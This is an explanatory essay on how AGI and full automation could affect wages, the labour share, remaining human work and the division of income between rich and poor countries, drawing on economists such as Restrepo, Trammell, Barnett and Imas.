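When machines can do all work, people and compute add to output separately. Each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output, so the economy can grow without more people. Each worker earns what the compute needed to replace them would produce.

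The labour share is H / (Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all the workers in a country and Q is the compute the country already has. The share tends to zero as Q grows. Suppose H and Q are both 100 units, so workers receive half of all income. If the country expands its compute to 9,900 units, total income rises 50-fold and the workers' share falls to 1 percent. They earn exactly as much as before, because 1 percent of the new income equals half of the old income.

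The labour share would approach zero only after the world's computing capacity had far exceeded that of the several billion brains in the human workforce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, based on an estimate from early 2023, and the capacity of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, all the world's computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, though computing capacity has grown since.

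Restrepo also argues that AGI can't reduce workers' total pay below its pre-AGI level. If it did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as they had before and earn their old wages. Competition would therefore keep total wages at least that high. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers also needed land, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for it.

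The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo uses an economy with no compute for comparison. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals the wage with no automation, which is why the first and last rows of the earlier table both show 1.0. Restrepo's result could therefore hold even if workers lost everything that machines had added to their pay.

Wages eventually reach the same level whether compute or algorithms limit automation, but the path there differs. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as they acquire more of it, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can replace a whole occupation at once. Workers with the last skill that machines lack for some kind of production may earn very high wages until a breakthrough automates that skill.

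### The wage ceiling and low-wage workers

The price of compute puts a ceiling on wages. Suppose $2 of compute can do an hour of some job. No employer will then pay a person more than $2 for that hour. Workers earning $1 an hour are still cheaper, so they keep their jobs until that compute costs less than $1. After that, they too must accept lower pay or lose the work.

The next table applies the ceiling to the Seattle and Lilongwe wages used earlier, assuming that workers produce the same amount and machines cost the same in both cities.

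| Cost of an hour's work by machine | Most that an employer pays in Seattle | Most that an employer pays in Lilongwe |
|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | $32.50 | $1.00 |
| $8.00 | $8.00 | $1.00 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The period in which machines are too expensive for Lilongwe but not for Seattle is therefore a stage on the way to full replacement. It ends when an hour of machine work costs less than $1. If robots cost twice as much to run in Lilongwe as in Seattle, the wage ceiling in Lilongwe is twice as high, and a labourer could eventually earn more there than in Seattle for the same physical work.

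Full replacement can also happen even if machines don't get cheaper. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that rising wages eventually make even expensive robots worth buying. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker always costs $20,000 a year. Employers in Lilongwe won't buy it while the wage there is $2,000, but if wages grow by 5 percent a year, they will reach $20,000 in about 47 years. Employers will then start buying robots, and further investment will stop raising wages. Wages in a poor country would therefore stop catching up with those in rich countries at $20,000, well below today's wage in Seattle.

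A low ceiling on dollar wages doesn't necessarily lower a worker's standard of living, because machines also lower prices. AI Frontiers gives the example of a shoemaker who competes with a machine that makes shoes much faster. The shoemaker earns less per pair, but food and clothing are cheaper too, so an hour of shoemaking may still buy as much as before. The lower pay buys less of anything that doesn't become cheaper, so if rents don't fall, the shoemaker may be unable to pay for housing.

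### When wages can rise despite full automation

Trammell shows that wages after full automation depend on how closely machines resemble people and on whether anything else is scarce. The table applies three of Trammell's formulas, in which K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers, set to 1. The wage without machines is 100.

| Assumption | Formula for output | Wage with 100 machines | Wage with 10,000 machines |
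|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do everything, but work slightly differently from people | (√K + √L)² | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Machines and people are identical | K + L | 100 | 100 |
| They are identical, and land or another input is fixed | √(K + L) | 10 | 1 |

With 10,000 machines in the first row, workers receive only about 1 percent of income, but their wage is 101 times its starting level. Workers contribute something slightly different from machines, and that difference becomes valuable when machines are extremely abundant. In the second row, robots are like immigrants with exactly the same skills as the existing workers. Once the economy has built enough workplaces for everyone, the wage returns to where it was. In the third row, robots crowd the land, so each worker produces less.

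Trammell thinks people who expect wages to collapse often assume the case in the third row without noticing. They ask why anyone would hire a person when a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do the same work. But if electricity can produce that much, its owner can charge a high price for it, and a worker who does the same job can charge a high price for their labour. Wages fall only if competition from machines makes each further hour of work less useful across the whole economy.

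Wages could still fall even when land is plentiful. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which investors choose between equipment that workers use, such as tractors, and robots that work alone. As robots become more productive, investors demand an equally high return from tractors and buy only the most useful ones. Workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their wages fall.

In this model, if a third of the income from work with equipment goes to the equipment, making robots four times as productive halves the wage. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Higher returns on robots also draw savings out of the poor region in the model by Alonso and colleagues, but here capital can shift from workers to robots within the same country.

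Some groups can also lose even when the average wage rises. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three kinds of worker. Wages fall for workers whose tasks AI can replace, such as translators and customer-service agents. They rise in line with national income for workers whose jobs AI neither replaces nor depends on, and rise more for workers who complement AI. Average wages could therefore fall in a country with many call-centre workers and few AI engineers even if they rose worldwide, but none of these models includes how the three groups are distributed among countries.

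### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance that wages fall too low to keep a person alive at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are personal guesses about wages, not starvation. People could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that they would.

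The argument starts with a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L now includes AGI workers as well as people, K is physical capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Since AGI workers are largely software and chips, they could multiply much faster than the railways and factories they work with. If labour's exponent is two-thirds and nothing else changes, ten times as many workers would cut the wage by 54 percent, and 1,000 times as many would cut it by 90 percent.

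This shortage would not last if AGI helped to build factories and improve technology. Barnett accepts that better technology could keep wages high for many years, but technology must have physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would raise output per unit of input by a factor of about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall because the number of AGI workers can keep rising while the amount of land cannot.

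Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a lower limit on wages, because if they fell too far, the population shrank and labour became scarce again. AGI would remove that limit, since it can keep working for any payment that covers its electricity and hardware. If AGI owners can also earn more by putting computers on a field than a farmer can by growing food there, land and food become more expensive as wages fall.

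How soon land would matter depends on its share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent. If land's share, c, is 0.05 and both workers and capital increase 1,000-fold, the wage falls by only about 29 percent, and a 41 percent improvement in technology would cancel the loss. A millionfold increase would only halve the wage. A shortage of land therefore looks much less urgent than a temporary shortage of factories. But the same percentage fall would be much more dangerous for a worker in Lilongwe than for one in Seattle, because the worker in Lilongwe is far closer to subsistence.

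The calculation assumes that natural resources' share of income stays at 5 percent. If land becomes harder to do without as everything else grows, its share rises and wages fall faster. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where natural resources receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. Scarce minerals slow investment until automation outpaces it.

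Other economists and AI researchers doubt that resources are so scarce. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a commenter argues that AGI would soon design around any shortage, since we know from brains that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a computer. These are strong objections to a forecast for the next few decades, but not to Barnett's argument about what happens after technology stops improving.

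Restrepo replies that AGI can't reduce the total of wages and land rents, even if the supply of land is fixed. That would help a Malawian family that owns its field, since the field would become more valuable, but a landless farm worker would face both lower wages and higher food prices.

Some writers reply that comparative advantage will always leave people something worth doing. Barnett answers that it guarantees work but not a wage high enough to live on, and Tabarrok concedes this. According to *What about the horses*, a follow-up to Tabarrok's essay, the main remaining disagreement is over Barnett's view that labour will be worth something but may be worth less than the cost of a person's food.

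Barnett's forecasts of a fall in wages by 2045 and by 2125 deserve different degrees of confidence. A fall by 2045 would require AGI, robots and a severe shortage of other capital within 20 years. A fall much later follows fairly directly if AGI workers can multiply without limit, technology stops improving and land stays essential. Neither argument justifies a two-in-three chance by 2125, since technology could still be far from its limits then.

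### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, attributes much of the disagreement to three rules that economists have drawn from history. When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and its price falls. And the world economy doesn't keep growing by more than 100 percent a year.

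AGI breaks at least one of these rules because it is both a worker and a manufactured product. Under the rule about workers, AGI labour will stay expensive because there will always be more for it to do. Under the rule about products, it will become cheap because factories will keep making more chips and robots. Economists who follow the first rule expect people to keep good wages, while AI researchers who follow the second expect machines to undercut those wages.

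Byrnes argues that both forces would operate at once. If an AGI worker costs $1 an hour to supply and earns $20, investors will build more. If the price then falls to $1, entrepreneurs, some of them AGIs, will profit by finding new uses for the cheap labour, which pushes the price up again. Each round makes the economy larger, so consistently following the first two rules leads to growth that breaks the third. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because a person can't believe all three rules at once.

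The price of AGI labour depends on whether factories or new uses are growing faster. Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour. If competition pushed the price down to that level, a person working 2,000 hours a year could earn at most $200, a tenth of the Lilongwe wage. Economists who expect high wages must therefore explain why new uses would keep growing faster than the supply of machines.

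Readers of the essay objected that a price is high or low only in relation to other prices. An hour of work could buy more bread than it does today and still be worth a tiny share of the economy, as in the first row of Trammell's table. The first two rules would then both hold in some sense. This is a good objection to the claim that wages must collapse, but it doesn't weaken the argument for very fast growth. Fixed land or energy is a better reason to doubt that growth, since new factories can't make more of a truly fixed input. Byrnes mainly expects AGI to take over from people but sets that possibility aside.

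The economist Tom Cunningham thinks the two groups often mean different things by AGI. *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham's 2026 draft essay, uses the broad definition, which includes physical work. It adds 100 million AI workers that fit this definition to a standard model, roughly one for each advanced AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year.

If the total workforce doubles and labour's exponent is two-thirds, output rises by 59 percent even if capital doesn't grow. (Cunningham's draft puts the rise at a third.) The wage falls by 21 percent each time the workforce doubles, until capital catches up. Higher output pays for more capital, and the whole economy is soon roughly doubling every year, far faster than any growth in economic history.

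Counting each chip as one worker may overstate what a chip can do. An H100, the chip Cunningham uses as the unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so by Restrepo's figures matching one brain would take between 10 and 1,000 of them. At one doubling a year, that would delay the point at which Cunningham's model reaches 100 million workers by three to ten years, but it would not change the model's eventual outcome.

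Cunningham also considers the objection that firms and countries adopt technology slowly. Suppose that the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. Actual output would grow by just 3.5 percent in the first year, but by more than 50 percent in the fifth, because the gap would have become so large. The weak point is the assumption that a country can always close the same percentage of the gap. Until robots do the installing, a country that can install 1,000 robots a year can't install 30,000 just because better ones exist.

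Many economists expect moderate growth because some essential task will still need people and become a bottleneck. Cunningham replies that, by definition, AGI hasn't arrived if such a task exists. Those economists may be right that it won't arrive for decades, but that is a forecast about technology, not about how AGI would affect the economy.

Cunningham cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts expected rapid AI progress to add only about 1.5 percent to growth, compared with slow progress. In the survey's rapid scenario, which Cunningham considers close to AGI, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can reach their highest level ever when machines do most tasks, then collapse when machines do all of them, so the experts may have been picturing an economy that still had bottlenecks.

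Academic habits may add to the disagreement. In a comment on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an economist who works on AGI complains that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and that journal editors prefer small changes to established ones. One economist's experience is weak evidence, but if it is typical, it would help explain why so many published models stop before full automation. Those models mostly describe economies in which people still do some essential work, while Cunningham and Byrnes write about one that could run without human labour.

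## Work that might remain for people

An economy that could run without human labour might still employ people. The machines might all be in use for more valuable work, customers might prefer a person, or the law might require one.

### Comparative advantage

The economist Noah Smith relies on the first possibility in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people would still have a comparative advantage in the work where they are least far behind.

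In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $2,000 an hour as an engineer or $1,000 as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose the same person would produce $100 as an engineer. AI is then five times as productive as the person in medicine and 20 times as productive in engineering. If one unit of computing power sees patients while five people do engineering, together they produce $1,500 an hour. If they swap jobs, they produce $3,000, so the people should be doctors even though the AI is better at medicine.

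The doctors' pay depends on what else the AI could be doing. An AI that does $1,000 of medicine in an hour might hold five appointments worth $200 each. While engineering firms will pay $2,000 for that hour, each AI appointment costs $400, so no patient buys one. As more data centres open, those firms run out of projects worth $2,000 an hour and the price of AI falls.

| Price of an hour of AI | Cost of an AI appointment | Most that a human doctor can earn in an hour |
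|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 | $1 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

The doctor has a job in every row, and medicine is always the best job available. In the last row it pays $200 a year, which illustrates Barnett's point that comparative advantage guarantees work but not a wage high enough to live on.

People may not find work at all if employing them has costs beyond their wages. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that firms would design their production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. One human in the process could slow down the rest. If a person's work is worth $1 an hour but the delay costs the firm $2, the firm won't hire them.

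Smith argues that AI will stay expensive however much of it there is, because a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for it. Recent prices partly support this. Patel notes that an H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better. The longer record supports the argument less. The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. People kept finding new uses for computing, but its price fell faster than those uses grew.

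Capacity to run the most advanced AI is still small compared with the human workforce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. Because agents can work around the clock, they could work as many hours as about 145 million to 750 million full-time workers. The same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so only the best AI is scarce. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the price in the table would fall from $2,000 to 50 cents in a little over three years.

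Smith's argument also holds only if AI is limited by a shortage of something people don't need, such as chips, rather than energy or land. When cars arrived, horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things and their feed was getting cheaper, but they disappeared from cities because the land and human effort they required had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. Such laws would have to cover most of the world, since AI can serve customers from whichever country allows it, so workers in a country like Malawi would depend on limits set in the United States and China.

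### Customers who prefer a person

If customers want a human to do a job, that job could remain even if AI were plentiful. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", in which the person is part of what the customer buys. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters as well as artists. Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop.

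People's spending shifts as they get richer, as it did from food to manufactured goods and later to services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. In the United States, the richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, more people may spend the way rich people do now.

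Experiments on what people will pay for human work give mixed results. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied what they told bidders about AI's part in making the print and the number of copies. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and of an AI-made one by 21 percent. This is an advantage for human artists, but it comes partly from rarity, and most work isn't rare, since a nurse who sees 20 patients a day, for example, can't offer each of them something that nobody else has.

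Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found no premium for human work. They gave 654 people the start of a short story, labelled as written by either a human or AI, and measured how much money and effort people would give to finish it. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI work, but they offered just as much to read the rest and spent just as long on it. Almost 40 percent said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story, according to Stuff (2025). People may therefore be willing to pay less for human work than surveys of their preferences alone suggest.

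Where a premium for human work exists, it depends on the label. Columbia Business School describes a test with 28 images, half lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. People generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure. Artists who use AI may also lose some of their advantage. In experiments reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued work less when the label mentioned AI, even if AI had only assisted a human artist.

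Philip Trammell doubts that a taste for human work will keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) sets out his reasons with a formula for how satisfied people are with what they buy:

satisfaction = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services, which can't grow much because the number of people is limited. N is the most satisfaction that any quantity of machine-made goods can provide. If N never changes, people eventually have so many machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly all their money on human services. But inventions raise N. A smartphone, for example, provides satisfaction that no quantity of the goods available in 1900 could. The table applies the formula with L set at 1.

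| Quantity of machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services if N stays at 10 | Share if new products raise N as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 | 52 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent | 1 percent |

Trammell thinks history looks like the right-hand column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People today are far richer but spend very little of their money on singers, because there are many other things to buy. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the economy, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent.

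Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because teaching, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. These jobs are a much better basis for the argument than concerts. But until now a patient who wanted nursing had to hire a human nurse, so the size of the sector doesn't show how many patients would pay extra for a human. Imas agrees that the data are missing and wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without a person in each part of it.

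Even if people still prefer a human for some work, that work could take fewer hours. In Patel's interview, Imas describes a doctor whose only remaining task is to deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. If that takes five minutes instead of the 30 an appointment used to take, patients would have to book six times as many appointments to keep the same number of doctors fully employed.

Customers also have limited time, and machines will keep improving the alternatives to human company. Trammell compares this with taxis, where some passengers already prefer a driverless car and wouldn't take a human driver even for free. A person who likes live theater may still watch more films than plays. This competition for time seems a serious problem for entertainment but less of one for care, since a lonely patient may want human company more than anything a machine can offer.

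Imas accepts that the labour share may fall while the relational sector remains a substantial part of rich economies. Restrepo's model also leaves room for relational work, as long as growth doesn't depend on it. Imas and Trammell disagree about whether the sector's share of spending will settle at a useful level or keep shrinking. Even if it settles at a useful level, most of the money could go to a few stars whose performances reach millions of people, leaving little for other workers.

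### Licences, courts and checking AI's work

The law can reserve a job for people regardless of what customers want. Most countries require human judges and legislators, and many let only licensed people practise medicine or law. Imas notes that a client who hires a lawyer is partly paying for someone to be accountable for the result.

Trammell calls these protections "transitional". People have changed how they govern themselves many times, from small bands to empires, and Trammell expects AI-run political systems to outcompete others once they are much more efficient. That could take a very long time, because a country made rich by AI could easily afford slow human judges, and voters might insist on them. But courts and parliaments employ few people, so they can't make up for the jobs lost elsewhere.

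Licensing rules protect far more workers, but they harm customers, especially where licensed people are scarce. If Kenya, which has few doctors, allowed only them to diagnose illness, many patients would get no diagnosis. Poor countries have the most to lose from such rules, which would protect only a small, well-paid group there.

Checking AI's work might employ more people. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task, which more computing power keeps lowering, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. They point out that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. A bridge design is much harder to judge. They therefore expect engineers and doctors to earn their living by checking what machines produce and taking responsibility for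 it.

How much work people will have checking AI's output depends on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose AI designs 1,000 buildings, one of which will collapse and cause $10 million of damage. If the design firm must pay for all the damage, a check that is certain to find the fault is worth up to $10,000 per building to the firm. If the firm pays a tenth of the damage, the check is worth up to $1,000. If it pays nothing, it has no financial reason to check. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI without checking its output unless governments make them liable for the damage.

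Catalini and colleagues also call the work precarious. Junior engineers learn to spot errors by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts. Each time the remaining experts correct a machine, they produce training data that helps it replace them. Catalini and colleagues warn against letting AI check AI, because systems with similar training can miss the same errors.

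That warning makes sense for today's systems but is less convincing for AGI. Checking is a task, so AGI could by definition do it as well as a person, and firms could use several differently trained systems to reduce shared errors. Someone would still have to be liable for damage, but liability requires money more than labour. An insurer with large reserves and hardly any staff could guarantee a million bridge designs, and the income would go to its shareholders. Governments could still require a person to sign off on the work, but MIT Sloan reports that Catalini doubts whether rules confining AI to assisting people would last under competitive pressure.

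### Who could sell this work

Most of the work described in this section has to be done near the customer, so a waiter in Lilongwe can't serve people in Seattle who have grown rich from AI. Imas says the argument works best for rich countries and that the outlook is "potentially more worrying" for countries that depend on making commodities for them.

Migration would let workers from poor countries reach those customers. A Malawian nurse who moved to Seattle could benefit from patients' preference for human care and send money home. But unemployment in the rich country could lead its government to admit fewer migrants, as with Tajik workers in Russia.

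Tourism might still provide work, because customers have to travel to see attractions such as Kenya's wildlife and beaches, and they may want a human guide. But to pay a million people $2,000 a year each, a country would need four million visitors a year who each added $500 to local wages. Countries with famous sights and safe airports could gain a lot, but most poor countries couldn't employ much of their workforce this way.

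People can sell some kinds of human work abroad without leaving home. A weaver in Bangladesh can export a handmade rug, and a tutor in Nairobi can teach by video. Their customers would need proof that a person did the work, since a robot could weave the same rug and AI could imitate the tutor on screen. Catalini and colleagues expect cryptographic records to provide such proof. Low-income sellers would then depend on certificates that foreign buyers trust.

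Competition among sellers could be a bigger problem than proof. The blogger Gijs observes that if many people who lost their jobs opened bakeries, the price of artisanal bread would fall until some could no longer make a living. The same could happen worldwide. If rich customers spent $100 billion a year on handmade goods from abroad, 10 million makers could earn $10,000 each before costs, but 500 million would earn only $200 each.

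Checking AI's work is easier to sell online, and an engineer in India would charge less than one in America. But a licence is usually valid only in the country that issued it, and an American client may want someone it can sue in an American court. Indian engineers might therefore do the checking while an American firm signs the result and keeps most of the fee.

People in poor countries can also work for each other, as most do now. A hairdresser in Lilongwe may keep every customer even if a robot cuts hair better. But those customers need an income, and they will spend part of it on machine-made goods from abroad. If they spend 30 cents of every dollar on services from local people and 70 on imports, each dollar that enters the country supports only about 43 cents of such work (30 cents the first time someone spends it, 9 the second, and so on). The hairdresser's pay would depend on how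 many dollars came in from exports, relatives abroad, foreign aid or shares in the companies that own the machines.

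## Who receives the income if human labour is replaced

If wages shrink, the income goes to whoever owns the compute, robots, AI firms, land, minerals and energy that production still needs. Almost every adult has some labour to sell, but the poorer half own only about 2 percent of the world's wealth.

Two countries can therefore earn the same wages today and have very different incomes once machines do the work. Suppose each earns $60 billion in wages, and the first earns another $70 billion from assets while the second earns $10 billion. Wages then make up 60 percent of their combined income of $200 billion. The table shows what happens if the labour share falls to 10 percent, assuming that wages fall equally in both countries and that each keeps its present share of all income from assets (seven-eighths and one-eighth).

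| | First country's income | Second country's income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of 60 percent | $130 billion | $70 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Labour share of 10 percent, same combined income | $167.5 billion | $32.5 billion | 5.2-fold |
| Labour share of 10 percent, combined income doubles | $335 billion | $65 billion | 5.2-fold |
| Labour share of 10 percent, combined income triples | $502.5 billion | $97.5 billion | 5.2-fold |

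If combined income does not grow, the second country loses more than half its income. It gains only if combined income slightly more than doubles. In both countries, workers without assets need combined income to grow sixfold before their wages recover. But without growth, the first country's government has $157.5 billion of asset income to tax for their benefit, while the second country's government has $22.5 billion.

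### Who owns AI now

In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. A few other places supply the equipment. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

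Some of a company's profits can go to shareholders in other countries. Foreign investors own about 70 percent of TSMC, so much of what it earns leaves Taiwan. Norway has no leading AI company, but its oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including a stake in Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. The fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. Nigeria's sovereign fund has a few billion dollars, or less than $20 for each Nigerian. Patel guessed on his podcast that Nigeria doesn't own much of the memory maker SK Hynix or of Anthropic.

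Countries fall into roughly five groups, although some belong to more than one. China, for example, hosts AI firms and is also the world's largest manufacturer.

| Position | Examples | Income that could replace wages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts of AI firms | United States, China | Profits of AI firms and taxes on them | A small group may own most of the shares |
| Chip suppliers | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | Profits from chips, memory and machinery | Foreign shareholders take part of the profit, and rivals may catch up |
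| Energy and mineral exporters | Saudi Arabia, Chile, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Royalties and profits from oil and mines | Rulers or foreign companies may keep the money |
| Middle-income manufacturers | Mexico, Thailand, Vietnam | Factories, industrial land and some savings | Foreign companies own many of the factories |
| Young, poor countries with few assets | Malawi, Burundi | Farmland and aid | The government has little to tax |

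Manufacturing countries may lose more income than the table suggests. Samsung makes a large share of its phones in Vietnam. If robots replaced the workers there, Vietnam would lose their wages and keep only the taxes Samsung pays and its local purchases, while the profits would go to Samsung's shareholders.

Mineral exporters could do better than countries with more industry. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt and Chile about a quarter of its copper, and robots need both metals. Malawi has no comparable resource, and about half of its people are under 18. A young population is an advantage only while the economy needs workers. If AI replaces them, each new adult still needs an income but adds almost nothing to the country's capital.

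It is less clear whether India would gain. *The Abundance Paradox*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, groups it with the United States, China and parts of Europe as likely to gain because they have advanced chip industries, large datasets, skilled people and computing capacity. These advantages help a country build AI, but skilled people are valuable only while AI still depends on them. If AGI could do an engineer's job, India's millions of engineers would need shares in AI companies to receive part of the income, but few of them own many shares.

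### Sharing at home and sharing abroad

Rich countries already have the means to support people who earn no wages. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in the American magazine The Argument, points out that they have working tax systems and safety nets, and that higher productivity would make benefits easier to afford. The common worry that taxes and benefits discourage work would also matter less if the economy hardly needed workers. Politicians who ignored millions of unemployed voters would probably lose elections.

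A garment worker in Dhaka has no vote in those elections. The Argument finds little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Tech Policy Press similarly expects governments to deal with inequality at home before inequality between countries, because they have stronger incentives to do so. Trade and migration have reduced world poverty partly because rich countries gained from them too, for example by getting cheap shirts from Bangladesh. American taxpayers would get nothing obvious in return for supporting Bangladeshis.

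Rich countries have become several times richer since the early 1960s, but the share of national income their governments give as aid has fallen from about 0.5 percent then to about 0.33 percent in 2024. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the United Nations target of 0.7 percent that year. Aid totalled about $212 billion in 2024, and several large donors, including the United States, have since made deep cuts.

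The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China together earn about $22.7 trillion a year. If labour's share of that income fell from 60 to 10 percent, wages would drop by about $11 trillion a year, and replacing them would cost more than 50 times the aid given in 2024. Some of the $11 trillion would go to owners inside these countries, whom their governments could tax, but much of it would go abroad if foreigners owned the machines.

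Fast growth would make the bill easier to pay. The bill is about 18 percent of the donors' present national income, which voters would almost certainly reject. If that income grew tenfold, which would take about 14 years at 18 percent growth, the same bill would be 1.8 percent of it. That is still more than five times the share they give now, but less than many countries spend on defence.

Helping only the poorest countries would be much cheaper. The World Bank's low-income group has roughly 600 million people, and average income is below about $1,150 in each of its countries. Half of their combined income is therefore less than $350 billion, which is under twice the aid given in 2024. Even that overstates the cost of replacing wages, because many of these people live partly on food they grow themselves. Most of the cost of helping a wider group comes from middle-income countries such as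 India and Indonesia, which are too large for any existing aid programme to support.

Rich countries may share some things for selfish reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the British research organisation GovAI, notes that Trump administration officials have favoured spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. The UN's AI Advisory Body wants sharing to support development and countries' control over their own future. Rivalry between the United States and China could well bring Kenya cheap AI services, but Kenyans who had lost their jobs would still need money for food.

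### The intelligence curse

A country that receives this income may not share it among its own people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI can do the work. Most governments get their revenue from taxing workers' income and spending, so they benefit from keeping people healthy and educated. For example, a worker who pays $15,000 a year in tax for 40 years contributes $600,000, far more than the $150,000 their schooling might cost. If AI does that person's job, the government gets no return on the schooling and collects its revenue from data centres instead.

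The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to have bad governments and poor citizens. A ruler who can live on oil revenue needs only the oil fields and people to guard them. In Equatorial Guinea, oil raised average income to among the highest in Africa, but much of the population stayed poor under a president who has held power since 1979. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect everywhere, because it would make capital and resources far more important than people.

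They also expect social mobility to end. In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off the layers above, until AI runs some of them entirely. People without capital could then no longer work their way up, and those already rich would stay at the top.

Other oil producers have shared their resource wealth. Norway saves its oil revenue in a national fund and spends part of the returns on public services. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The Argument also cites the Persian Gulf states, several of which have given their citizens high living standards. The resource curse is therefore only a tendency, and economists dispute how much of it oil causes, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries never developed.

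Each of these cases has a limitation. Norway was a rich democracy with honest institutions before it found oil. Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, when the state budget ran short, which shows how easily a government can reduce a payment that people have no other way to secure. In Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, most residents are foreign workers, who do not receive citizens' benefits. These Gulf states are therefore good evidence that a state can share wealth without needing its citizens' labour, but also that it may exclude non-citizens.

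In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people who do little paid work, above all the elderly. These systems last because people enforce the rules on each other. If one rich citizen evades taxes, everyone else's taxes fund the legal system that punishes the evasion. Robot owners could keep such systems going in the same way.

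The comparison with pensioners is reassuring but incomplete, because pensioners worked for decades and today's workers pay for them partly in the expectation of the same treatment later. After full replacement, nobody would have that claim. People would also lose the ability to strike, which Trammell and Ho accept may have helped workers win democracy and welfare. To illustrate direct control over capital, they discuss an extreme substitute in which each citizen legally owns some machinery and can switch it off. They acknowledge that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would be extremely dangerous.

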